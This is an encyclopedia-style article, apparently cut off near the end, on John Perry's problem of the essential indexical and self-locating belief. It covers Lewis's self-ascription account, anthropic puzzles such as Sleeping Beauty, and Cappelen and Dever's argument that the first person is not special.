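# Perry's messy shopper and the essential indexical

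## Perry's argument that "I" cannot be replaced

The problem of the essential indexical, in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns beliefs that people express with words such as "I", "now" and "here". These words are called indexicals, and their reference depends on who uses them, when and where. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001), Fred and Wilma both utter "I am female" but say different things. The American philosopher John Perry gave the problem its name and its best-known example in 1979. He argued that certain beliefs explain what a person does only when stated with an indexical, and that the traditional theory of belief cannot accommodate them.

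In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls following a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor, up one side of a tall counter and back down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his own cart.

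Perry correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He didn't have the belief he would have put as "I am making a mess" until the end, and gaining it seems to explain why he stopped. The paper is about what exactly he came to believe, and Perry spends most of it showing that the obvious answers fail.

Perry gives two other cases with the same structure. In one, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then he suddenly gets up and goes. His belief that the meeting starts at noon can hardly explain the change, because he held it all along. The change is explained by his coming to believe that the meeting starts *now*. In the other case, a hiker who wrote the guidebook to the Desolation Wilderness is lost there. He is standing beside Gilmore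 Lake, wants to leave, and knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake trail by trail. But he can't tell whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake, Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake, so he stays put. He sets off when he comes to believe that *this* is the Mt. Tallac trail and *that* is Gilmore Lake.

Perry calls beliefs about who, where or when one is "locating beliefs". Later writers mostly say "self-locating beliefs", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) warns against taking the metaphor of location too literally, since the messy shopper's trouble has nothing to do with his place in space or time. He needs to realize that, of the people who might be spilling sugar, he is the one doing it.

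### The replacement test

Perry takes the words someone uses to explain an action, replaces the indexical with a name or description of the same thing, and checks whether they still explain the action. Suppose he had said, speaking of himself by name as Charles de Gaulle did, "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess." Perry argues that this seems to explain why he looked in his own cart only because listeners assume he knows that he is John Perry.

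Perry exposes the assumption by trying the wrong name. "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" does not explain why Perry stopped. If he adds "and I believe that I am de Gaulle", it explains his stopping as well as "John Perry is making a mess" does when he adds "and I believe that I am John Perry". Both explanations depend on an extra belief that has "I" in it, so using a name only moves the indexical to another sentence. The same is true of the professor. "I believe the meeting starts at noon" explains his leaving if he also believes that it is now noon. If he had thought it was five in the afternoon, it would not normally explain his leaving.

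The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a second way to run the test. Every other customer in the shop could believe that John Perry is making a mess, or that the man in the blue shirt is, and none of them would reach into their own cart. So even if Perry acquired such a belief at the crucial moment, that kind of belief would not explain what he did next.

An indexical is essential if replacing it with any name or description would lose the explanation of what someone did. Some critics reply that replacing one name with another can also lose the explanation, and that Perry's cases are therefore nothing new.

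The basic observation was not new in 1979. Perry credits Hector-Neri Castañeda with making many of the same points in the 1960s. *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* (Shigeta, 2010) retells one of Castañeda's examples, in which a man reads in the newspaper that the editor of a journal called *Soul* has come into two million dollars. He has not yet heard that the board has made him the editor, so he knows that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire without knowing that he himself is one.

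### The doctrine of propositions

Perry's own contribution was to turn the observation against a general theory of belief. He calls it the "doctrine of propositions" and finds it in the German logician Gottlob Frege, though he strips out Frege's terminology. It has three tenets:

1. Belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is whatever the "that"-clause in a report of the belief stands for. "Carter believes that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia" relates Carter to the proposition that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia.
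2. Propositions are true or false outright. None is true for one person and false for another, or true in the morning and false in the afternoon.
3. Propositions are fine-grained. For two "that"-clauses to stand for the same proposition, it isn't enough that they ascribe the same relation to the same objects; they must also involve the same concepts. Carter might believe that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia without believing that it is the capital of the largest state east of the Mississippi, although Georgia is that state.

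The requirement that propositions be fine-grained is the hardest of these to state exactly. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, offers a usable version, on which two sentences would express different beliefs if a rational person who understands both accepts one and rejects the other. Someone can accept "Mark Twain was a writer" and reject "Samuel Clemens was a writer", so those are two beliefs, even though Twain and Clemens were the same man. On this doctrine, beliefs differ only if the propositions believed differ, so there must also be two propositions.

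Philosophers call belief in a complete proposition, one that is true for everyone or false for everyone, *de dicto* belief. For example, one can believe *de dicto* that the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess. But "I am making a mess" does not by itself identify such a proposition, because another customer who said those words at the same moment would have been wrong. Anyone who holds the doctrine of propositions should be able to name the missing concept that belongs in place of "I" and fits only Perry.

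### Four attempts at a repair

A defender of the doctrine may treat "I" as a convenience of conversation. On this view, whenever Perry uses it he has in mind some concept that fits him alone, perhaps a different one each time, and doesn't bother to tell his hearers which. Suppose the concept is "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". In that case, he came to believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi is making a mess.

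Perry has two objections. The first repeats the replacement test, since this belief would get him to stop only if he also believed that *he* was the only such philosopher. The second seems more damaging because it doesn't depend on what explains his behavior. Suppose he has forgotten that he shaved that morning and that he went to the A & P instead of the Safeway. Then the description does not fit him, and the proposition that the defender supplies is false, yet his belief that he was making a mess was true. There is also little reason to think that people always have such a description ready. A man who thinks it is now time to rake the leaves need not have any concept that singles out the present moment.

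The next proposal uses *de re* belief, which is belief about a particular thing or person however the believer thinks of it. Philosophers had already introduced this notion for other purposes. For example, Patrick believes that the dean is wise. He has never heard of Frank, who lives next door to the dean, but an acquaintance of Frank's could correctly report that Patrick believes Frank's neighbour to be wise. The report leaves open how Patrick thinks of the man. The object of the belief is a proposition made up of the man himself and the condition of being wise. If propositions can contain people as well as concepts, perhaps Perry himself, rather than a concept, can fill the place of "I".

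On the simplest account of *de re* belief, one believes something of a person if some concept fits the person and one believes the matching *de dicto* proposition. This is too permissive. Everybody believes that the next president will be the next president, so if Nixon is in fact going to win, the account implies that everybody believes of Nixon that he will be the next president, including those who are sure he will lose. Philosophers such as David Kaplan and Jaakko Hintikka therefore demanded more of the concept; Kaplan required it to be a "vivid name" of the person for the believer. Such requirements cannot help with the supermarket case, because if Perry can believe that he is making a mess without having any concept that fits him, stricter rules about which fitting concepts count only make the problem worse.

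So Perry lets the defender drop these conditions and take *de re* belief as given. He then imagines mirrors at both ends of the counter. As he pushes his cart, he sees a shopper with a leaking sack in a mirror and thinks he is seeing a reflection of the man in the other aisle, but it is a reflection of a reflection of himself. He points and says "I believe that he is making a mess." He now believes, of John Perry, that John Perry is making a mess, which is the *de re* belief that was supposed to explain his stopping. Yet instead of stopping, he speeds up to catch the man.

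The mirror case is the best part of the paper. Perry grants his opponent everything he asks for: the shopper who sees himself in the mirror believes the right proposition about the right person. Yet because he doesn't realize that he is that person, he doesn't stop to fix his own torn sack.

**Propositions true only for a person at a time.** If no proposition that is true outright captures what Perry came to believe, one could drop the requirement that propositions be true outright. Logicians already treated a proposition as a function from an index, such as a possible world or a time, to a truth-value. If the index is a pair of a person and a time, then "I am tired now" is true at the pair of person *a* and time *t* if and only if *a* is tired at *t*. "You will be tired" is true at that pair if and only if the person whom *a* is addressing at *t* is tired at some time after *t*. "I am making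 a mess" now stands for a complete proposition, which is true for Perry in the aisle that day and false for most people most of the time.

Perry answers that one can believe such a proposition true *for* someone without being that person. In the supermarket, he believed that the proposition was true for him at that moment. Another shopper, who saw the sugar pouring out, also believed that it was true for Perry at that moment, and left his own cart alone. One could further require that the person and time of the belief be the person and time for which the proposition is believed true, but Perry's example of the professor shows that this is still not enough. For hours, the professor has believed that what "My meeting starts now" expresses is true for him at noon. At noon, the time of his belief is also the time for which he believes the proposition true, yet he stays seated because he hasn't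 noticed that it is noon. He would have to believe that the time in question is *now*, which is the belief the account was meant to analyse.

This is the least secure of Perry's refutations. Ted Sider says in a teaching handout, *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, that Perry misconstrues the proposal. A defender can insist that the shopper simply believes the relativized proposition, which is different from believing it true for a particular person. The onlooker does not believe it in that sense. David Lewis built his rival theory, published in the same year, on a closely related idea. Sider sees a different problem with the proposal, in ordinary reports of belief. When someone who is sitting tells a friend "You believe that I am sitting", he doesn't mean that the friend has the belief the friend would express as "I am sitting". So on this proposal the words after "that" no longer name what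 the person believes.

Perhaps Perry's "I am making a mess" expressed a proposition that was true outright but that only he can express, which would explain why nobody can find other words for it. Others can tell that the proposition exists, perhaps by analogy with their own case, but they have no access to it. Similarly, everyone can express at noon what the professor means by "The meeting starts now", but no one has access to that proposition afterwards. Frege seems to have accepted something like this for "I".

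Here Perry admits that he has no conclusive argument. Someone who already believes that the universe contains many private perspectives as well as the common world will find such propositions congenial. Perry believes only in the common world and doesn't think the example of the messy shopper should change his mind, but he presents this as a preference. Ninan wonders whether the propositions need to be private, since a fellow shopper might well believe the same proposition and express it by telling Perry, "You are the one making the mess." But then the problem of the onlooker returns, because a belief that both shoppers share cannot explain why only one of them goes to his cart.

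### Belief states

All four repairs place the change in *what* Perry believed. Perry himself proposes that the change was in his condition, which he calls his belief state, and that philosophers were wrong to assume that belief states and things believed correspond one to one.

Perry makes the argument with an imagined true-false exam about the wilderness, which the lost author takes before and after he works out where he is. He will mark "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" the same way both times, and the same way he would have marked it at home. His answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" will change from "False" or "Unsure" to "True". Suppose lost campers all over the wilderness then take the exam. Those who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true will all take the path up the mountain from the shallow end of whatever lake they are standing at, if they have the guidebook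 and want to leave. To predict what campers will do, we should therefore sort them by their answers to the sentences with indexicals.

Every good-hearted person who notices sugar on a supermarket floor and is ready to say "I am making a mess" can be expected to look in their cart. These people share a belief state but not a belief, since each believes something about a different person, and some are right and some wrong. Professors ready to say "The department meeting is starting now" also share a belief state, though how they respond depends on where they are. Those down the hall walk to the meeting, those across campus curse and feel guilty, and those on leave smile.

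A belief state and its context, meaning who is in the state and when, together determine what the person believes, usually a *de re* proposition about the person or the time. Perry took this structure from Kaplan's work on indexicals. In *Demonstratives* (1977), Kaplan distinguishes the *content* of a sentence, what someone says with it on a given occasion, from its *character*, the fixed rule that takes each context to a content, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Perry's belief states correspond to characters, and the things believed correspond to contents.

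A person's belief state can change while what he believes stays the same, and the reverse can also happen. As a meeting approaches and passes, a professor who keeps track of the time goes from the state he would express as "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" and then to "The meeting has begun". Throughout, he believes the same thing about noon, that it is when the meeting begins. The first state calls for him to prepare, the second to get moving, and the third to apologize. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years, is the reverse case. He wakes in the same belief states in which he fell asleep. Because the context has changed without his noticing, those states now give him a whole new set of beliefs, most of them false, including the belief that he is a young man.

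Perry can also keep what was plausible in the idea of private propositions. Every customer in the shop can believe that John Perry is the one spilling sugar, and every customer can be in the state that goes with "I am making a mess". But only John Perry can hold that belief by being in that state. Similarly, only he can scratch his own back by reaching behind himself, and neither case involves a private fact.

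Sider asks how Perry's view really differs from the relativized propositions he rejected, if a character specifies *how* one believes. The best answer is probably that Perry leaves belief reports unchanged. The onlooker and the enlightened shopper both believe that Perry is making a mess, they agree with each other, and what they agree on is true outright. But what a person believes no longer explains by itself what the person does. In *Demystifying the Myth* (2022), a review of Perry's 2019 book on the subject, María de Ponte reports that he now keeps the old doctrine's claim that propositions are true or false outright, modifies its claim that belief is a relation to a proposition, and rejects its demand that the proposition also capture how things look to the believer.

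Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, denies ever claiming that people need an "I" or a "now" in their heads before they can act, though a number of readers took him to mean this. A man at a bar who sees a full mug of beer arrive in front of him will reach for it and drink without needing an inner word for himself. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, says the same of a newborn at the breast. He explains there that the indexical is essential to the explanation that one person gives another. For example, a patient who answers a doctor's "Why are you here today?" with "John Perry is having a lot of headaches" has not been much help. The denial is fair to the 1979 argument, which tests explanations and treats states as the causes of action. But the readers' interpretation is understandable, because the 1979 paper says that locating beliefs "seem essentially indexical".

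The 1979 paper does not claim to give a full theory of belief. Near the end, Perry suggests a more radical version of his view, which would do away with objects of belief altogether. The shopper would stand in the relation *believing to be making a mess* to himself, rather than believing a proposition about himself. He could also stand in this relation to somebody else, and he could stand in it to himself in many ways, such as by seeing himself in the mirror or by thinking "I". *De dicto* belief, which the tradition treated as central, might then turn out to be an illusion.

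## Lewis's account of belief, and its use in anthropic puzzles

Perry's more radical suggestion, that the shopper stands in the relation *believing to be making a mess*, is close to the American philosopher David Lewis's general theory of belief. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) proposed that the things people believe are properties, and that to believe a property is to take oneself to have it, which he called self-ascription. When the shopper realizes that he is the one making a mess, he self-ascribes the property of making a mess, which the onlooker never does.

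Lewis's account also has to cover most ordinary beliefs, which don't seem to be about the believer at all. He takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If someone believes that superglue dissolves in acetone, then on Lewis's account she self-ascribes the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Each proposition corresponds to exactly one such property, so replacing propositions with properties loses no information. But there are more properties than propositions. Everyone in a world shares the property of inhabiting it, whereas a property like making a mess can belong to only some of them. So *de se* belief, which is belief about oneself as oneself, includes *de dicto* belief as a special case. Lewis concludes that all belief is self-locating, whether believers locate themselves among possible worlds, as in the superglue example, or among the people in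 one world, as the shopper does.

Lewis credits W. V. Quine with a nearly equivalent device. Quine imagined a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. A set of possible worlds does not clearly capture what the cat wants, because some worlds contain several cats just like it, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, and it is unclear whether the cat wants such a world or fears it. Quine therefore marked a point in space and time within each world. A possible world together with a marked individual, or a marked place and time, is called a centred world. The cat wants the world with several cats when the mark is on the cat on the roof, and fears the same world when the mark is on the cat in the dog's jaws. A set of centred worlds corresponds to a property, the one that all the marked individuals share, so the two devices serve the same purpose.

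Philosophers now usually mark a time as well as an individual, and another of Lewis's examples shows why. An insomniac knows which night it is and that he will spend all of it awake, wondering what time it is. He can locate himself as a whole person, but at 3:49 a.m. he can't self-ascribe being at 3:49 a.m. Lewis therefore treats the believer in such cases as a momentary slice of the man.

### The two gods

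In 1977 Perry had described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. The more he reads, the fewer possible worlds he might be in, but the books have no dot to show him his place in them. In practice they could help a good deal, because Lingens can also see his surroundings. If he learns that exactly one person in the world has just this view of the shelves, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, his problem is over. Lewis wanted a case that no amount of reading could fix, so he imagined two gods. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. His argument runs as follows:

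1. Each god knows exactly which possible world he lives in. Since propositions are sets of worlds, he knows every true proposition.
2. Neither god knows whether he is the one on the tallest mountain or the one on the coldest.
3. A god who found out would know more than he does now.
4. He would not know any more propositions, because he already knows all the true ones.
5. So some knowledge is not knowledge of a proposition.

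On Lewis's account, the god on the tallest mountain doesn't self-ascribe the property of living there. Knowing which world he lives in isn't enough for him to do so, because the other god lives in the same world but not on that mountain.

The argument depends on whether its first two premises can be true together. Some philosophers hold that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. They could say that there is a duplicate of the gods' world in which the two gods have swapped mountains, and that a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which of these worlds is his. That would make the first premise false. Lewis replies that the duplicate is irrelevant, because even if the god on the tallest mountain knows that he lives in the original world, that world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be on either. He does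 know the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But if the other god said those words, they would express a different, false proposition. Since he doesn't know which god he is, he doesn't know which proposition his own words express.

Robert Stalnaker rejects Lewis's case of the gods as impossible. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* explains that, on his view, people can be unsure who they are only if they are also unsure which world is actual. In each world that might be actual as far as a person knows, there is exactly one individual she might be. Stalnaker does use centred worlds to describe a believer's state, but what she believes is always an ordinary proposition. In *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Schwarz describes how Stalnaker handles apparent counterexamples, such as someone who wakes up and can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday.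 For Stalnaker, she is ignorant about a particular event, the thought she is now having. In some worlds that same thought occurs on a Monday, and in others on a Tuesday. Presumably a lost god could wonder in the same way which mountain this thought is occurring on.

Lewis's reply to the story of the swapped gods seems to apply here too: a god could know where each of two thoughts occurs without knowing which of them is his. Stalnaker has to deny this. Schwarz points out that, if Stalnaker is right, even someone with no evidence would already have to know, for every way the world might be, who she was in it and what time it was, which Schwarz finds plainly wrong.

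Lewis also has an objection that doesn't involve gods. Two people want to meet, and both know that one of them must turn left and the other right. They believe the same propositions and want the same outcome, yet they do different things. Neither is ignorant of anything, so an account of ignorance doesn't help Stalnaker here. He could perhaps appeal to the centres, which link each believer to a place in the world, but then a rational person's beliefs and desires would no longer settle what she does. This objection is stronger than the one about the gods. One can reasonably doubt that an omniscient god could be lost, and *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* finds Stalnaker's verdict on that case plausible, but it is much harder to doubt that people with the same information may have to act on it differently.

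### Heimson and Hume

Perry and Lewis agree that belief in complete propositions isn't enough but disagree about what to add, as another of Perry's examples shows. Heimson is a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume, and his state of mind may match Hume's as closely as you like. Hume was right to think he was Hume, but Heimson is wrong. Perry says that the two men are in the same belief state but believe different things, one about Hume and the other about Heimson. Lewis says that they believe the same thing, because each self-ascribes the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

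Lewis gives two reasons for preferring his description. First, Heimson and Hume are two different men, so the proposition that Heimson is Hume is true in no possible world. But Heimson's delusion doesn't seem to be belief in an impossibility, like getting a sum wrong, and being Hume is a possible property. Second, we attribute beliefs largely to explain what people do. If Heimson's head matches Hume's and he still believes something different, then his belief depends partly on things outside his head, which makes it less useful for explaining his behavior. Perry uses belief states to explain behavior instead. Lewis grants that Perry's scheme works as well as his own, and can even reproduce everything in it, but he doubts that the extra complexity has any benefit.

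Perry's account appears to explain agreement. Suppose Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he, Heimson, is Hume. Perry can say that the two men now agree because both believe of Heimson that he is Hume. They don't self-ascribe the same property, because the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume. Lewis answers by building *de re* belief out of self-ascription. The psychiatrist self-ascribes the property of treating a man who is Hume, and the man he is treating is in fact Heimson. He therefore believes of Heimson that he is Hume, and needs no further belief to do so. The believer's relation to the person has to be one that can carry information about that person, as treating or watching someone can.

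The same analysis covers Perry's shopper at the mirror, who self-ascribes the property of watching a man who is making a mess. He is that man, but he doesn't yet self-ascribe the property of making a mess. Lewis describes self-ascription as ascribing a property to oneself under the relation of identity. Some critics say this leaves self-ascription unexplained.

Caie and Ninan (2025) argue in *First-Person Propositions* (*Philosophers' Imprint*) that agreement poses a deeper problem for Lewis's account. If people believe propositions, two people agree when they believe the same one. It is hard to find a similar rule if beliefs are self-ascriptions of properties. Hume and Heimson both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, yet they disagree. It doesn't help to require that the two beliefs can't differ in truth value. If Heimson and another man, Marcus, both think they are Hume, both are bound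 to be wrong, but they still disagree about who Hume is.

Caie and Ninan go on to prove that, given some assumptions about agreement, Lewis's view often leaves a hearer unable to know what he must believe to agree with a speaker. Suppose Lingens now knows who he is but not whether the man talking to him is Lauben or Harold. The man says that he is tired. To agree, Lingens must self-ascribe a property that he has in exactly the worlds where the speaker is tired. If the speaker is Lauben, that could be the property of living in a world where Lauben is tired, and if the speaker is Harold, the property of living in a world where Harold is tired. Lingens can't tell which property he needs, though he has surely understood the man.

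A follower of Lewis can reply that Lingens only needs to self-ascribe the property of being addressed by a tired man. Under Caie and Ninan's assumptions, this doesn't count as agreement, because Lauben could have been tired without talking to Lingens. That is a demanding standard for ordinary conversation, though it may be the right one for agreement in the strict sense. Caie and Ninan still treat self-ascription as an important psychological relation, and explain it by belief in propositions together with certain other facts.

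### A choice between two libraries

The advantages of Lewis's version are clearest when someone has to act without knowing where he is. In decision theory, each possibility has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) and a value. The recommended act is the one with the highest expected value, the average of the values weighted by the credences. Lewis lets the possibilities be centred worlds instead of whole worlds.

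In Lewis's example, Lingens knows from books that one amnesiac is lost in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and another is lost in the stacks of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He has worked out that he is one of the two. Each man will go either down or up, so there are four kinds of world, and Lingens could be either man in any of them.

| What the two men do | If Lingens is at Stanford | If Lingens is at Widener |
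|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Gets out | Stays lost |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Gets out | Gets out |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Stays lost | Stays lost |
| Both go up | Stays lost | Gets out |

If both men go down, the same world contains a good case for Lingens and a bad one, about 3,000 miles apart. Lingens could know that this world was actual without knowing whether he gets out. So a theory that assigns value only to whole worlds leaves out the difference he cares about.

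Lewis gives no numbers, but suppose Lingens has credence 0.6 that he is at Stanford and 0.4 that he is at Widener, and that getting out is worth 1 and staying lost 0. Going down gets him out only if he is at Stanford, whatever the other man does, so its expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so he should go down. He is certain throughout that there is one man in each library, but this gives him no reason to prefer either direction.

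However, the example gives Lingens no reason to choose 0.6. Perry's and Lewis's cases show why credence has to range over positions within a world, but not how to divide it among those positions.

Lewis thought that decision theory would otherwise change "very little", but it needed more work because beliefs about the time go out of date. The usual rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, sets a person's new credences equal to her old ones conditional on what she has learned, so anything she is certain of stays certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule fails for Perry's professor. At half past eleven he is certain that it is not yet noon, and he needs to lose that certainty in time for his meeting.

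### Sleeping Beauty

Anthropic puzzles ask how to reason when the evidence includes facts about who, where or when one is. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made one of them famous. On Sunday, researchers explain their plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget having woken. They wake her again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

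When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three positions: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails positions belong to the same world, so she needs centred worlds to tell them apart. Elga argues that all three deserve equal credence. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, since the two wakings feel alike and the same propositions are true on both days. So she should already give the two tails positions equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers can toss the fair coin after the Monday waking without changing the problem, and the toss would still be in the future. So she should also give heads and Monday the same credence as tails and Monday before she learns the day. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so her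 credence in heads on waking is 1/3, and it rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would be waking up, so in his view she has learned nothing relevant to the coin. Her credence in tails is also 1/2, split equally between Monday and Tuesday at 1/4 each. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

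That last figure is hard to accept, because Beauty would then favor heads on a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. Elga's answer also has an odd consequence. On Sunday, Beauty is sure that her credence in heads will drop to 1/3 the next day, although she will learn nothing that rules out any possible world. According to Elga, her credence drops because the day has become relevant to the outcome of the toss. After waking, she gives heads a credence of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and the weighted average is 1/3.

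*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) reports that most published positions favor 1/3, and adds a new argument against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about the toss, so her credence in heads should be 1/2, with part of it on heads and Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she gave the four combinations of coin and day 1/4 each in the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3. A defender of Lewis can insist that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that her credence would then have to depend on something besides her evidence, which is awkward for a defender whose argument starts from the premise that Beauty gets no new evidence.

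Others reject both standard answers to the puzzle, or David Lewis's framework. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, defends a hybrid of the two answers. Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, gives heads a credence of 1/2 but the centred proposition "heads and it is Monday" only 1/3. Beauty knows on waking that if the coin landed heads, it is Monday, so the two credences can differ only if ordinary propositions are not a special kind of centred proposition. This directly challenges David Lewis's claim that *de se* belief includes *de dicto* belief.

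Elga and David Lewis both split the credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Elga defends a general principle behind that step in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him whose experiences are just like his own. Elga argues that he should then give equal credence to being Dr. Evil and being the duplicate. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical situations. Risk, in this sense, involves odds that one can put a number on, such as even odds, whereas Dr. Evil may have no idea which of the two he is.

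## Cappelen and Dever's case that the first person is not special

Perry and Lewis both think that beliefs about oneself require a change to the theory of belief, though they disagree about what the change should be. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that no change is needed and that "the entire topic is an illusion". They accept that people have beliefs they would express with "I", but deny that these beliefs raise any special problem or that action depends on them.

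In their book, Cappelen and Dever reject six explanatory roles that philosophers have given to indexicals. De Ponte, in *Demystifying the Myth*, considers two of these fundamental: that indexicals create special puzzles about replacing one term with another, and that they are essential to explaining action. Cappelen and Dever also object to Lewis's notion of self-ascription.

### Superman in the supermarket

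Cappelen and Dever say that the messy shopper is an ordinary Frege puzzle, a case in which someone accepts a claim about a thing under one name and rejects it under another. They retell the story without the crucial "I". In their version, a customer is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. She keeps passing Superman but can't find Kent. When she realizes that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops looking and tells Superman to clean up after himself.

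Perry's replacement test gives the same result for names as for "I". The customer's belief that Clark Kent is making a mess doesn't explain why she spoke to Superman, unless she also believed that Superman was Clark Kent. But nobody concludes that "Superman" is an essential name, or that beliefs about Superman need their own theory. Whatever solves the puzzle for names should also solve it for "I".

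Ninan thinks that *de se* beliefs raise a special problem, but in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* he grants that the shopper and the amnesiac Lingens both look like Frege puzzles. He finds a similar weakness in Lewis's argument that Heimson's delusion can't be belief in an impossible proposition. Heimson's supportive wife might also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief wouldn't be about herself.

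Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), and Ofra Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), also treat Perry's cases as Frege puzzles. Millikan argues that there are no mental indexicals, no inner counterparts of the word "I". Magidor argues mainly against Lewis. She imagines that the library where Lingens is lost has a book containing every truth about Hesperus, the evening star. He could read all of it and still not know whether Phosphorus, the morning star, is a planet, although both are Venus. Magidor leaves open whether *de se* beliefs form a category at all, and denies only that they would require changing the general theory of belief. Cappelen and Dever go further and say that terms such as "self-locating belief" denote nothing.

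De Ponte objects that Cappelen and Dever can retell only some of Perry's cases with names. The shopper, the hiker and the professor each come to believe in a new way something they already believed. Heimson and Hume are instead in the same state but believe different things, and Cappelen and Dever set their case aside as irrelevant. However, Ninan shows that cases like this can arise without an obvious indexical. If a different liquid filled the lakes on a distant planet and people there called it "water", a person on Earth and an exact duplicate there could be in the same state when they think "Water contains hydrogen", and only one of them might be right. A defender of Perry could answer that "water" has a hidden indexical, meaning roughly "the liquid in the lakes on *my* planet", but this view is contested.

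Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, have a better reply. They point out that anyone who started with the customer's beliefs, such as another shopper named Susan, could make the same discovery about Superman. But suppose Susan has been watching Perry spill sugar. She couldn't share his discovery by learning that Susan is making a mess, because she isn't. Nor could she share it by learning what she would express by telling Perry "You are making a mess." She believed that already, and Perry might have said the same words to the man in the mirror before he realized anything.

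Torre and Weber also argue that facts which are equally true for everyone can settle a Frege puzzle but not Perry's. Someone who learns that the same object is the bright one in both the morning and the evening sky can work out that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A man could know every such fact about a group of people and still not know which of them he is. Torre and Weber concede that the contrast isn't sharp, because people often think of things in relation to themselves, for example as "the man I met in the shop this morning". But this doesn't help the sceptics, since it suggests that many ordinary Frege puzzles involve self-locating beliefs too.

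Their most convincing case involves no ignorance. Suppose each of Lewis's two gods finds out which mountain he lives on. The gods now know everything and agree on every impersonal fact, but one thinks "I am on the tallest mountain" and the other thinks "I am on the coldest mountain". Their beliefs differ, yet this is not a Frege puzzle, because neither has mistaken one thing for two.

Ninan uses an example of Perry's to show how such a difference affects action. Two friends are walking in the woods when a bear attacks one of them. Both believe that it will maul him unless he curls up and plays dead, and both want him to survive. He curls up, and his friend calls for help. Each does the sensible thing, but together they make trouble for the following argument:

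1. If two people agree on the facts and on what they want to happen, they believe and desire the same things.
2. If two people believe and desire the same things, they will act in the same way, other things being equal.
3. So two people who agree on the facts and on what they want to happen will act in the same way, other things being equal.

The friends are a counterexample to the conclusion, so one of the premises must be false. Beliefs about Superman or Mark Twain don't seem to produce such counterexamples. If two people agree that Twain's grave is in Elmira and both want to visit it, both will look for routes to Elmira. Ninan concludes that what people agree on can't also explain their actions. Perry's theory is consistent with this, because it explains agreement by the thing believed and action by the belief state.

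Cappelen and Dever can reply that other things are not equal, because the two friends can do different things. This reply depends on their account of action.

### Action without "I"

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) compare two explanations of why François ducks under a table just before a gunman can shoot him.

| | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
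| Belief | François is about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
| Belief | I am François | |
| Belief, inferred from these | I am about to be shot | |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Belief | Ducking under the table will save me | Ducking under the table will save François |
| Action | I duck | François ducks |

Their opponents hold that an impersonal explanation of action, like the one on the right, is necessarily incomplete. Cappelen and Dever think it can be complete as it stands. Since this could end in a clash of intuitions, they describe ways in which action might work that would leave nothing out. In the book they offered the action inventory model:

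1. An agent's impersonal beliefs and desires produce impersonal intentions, such as the intention that François duck.
2. The agent also has an "action inventory", the range of actions he can perform.
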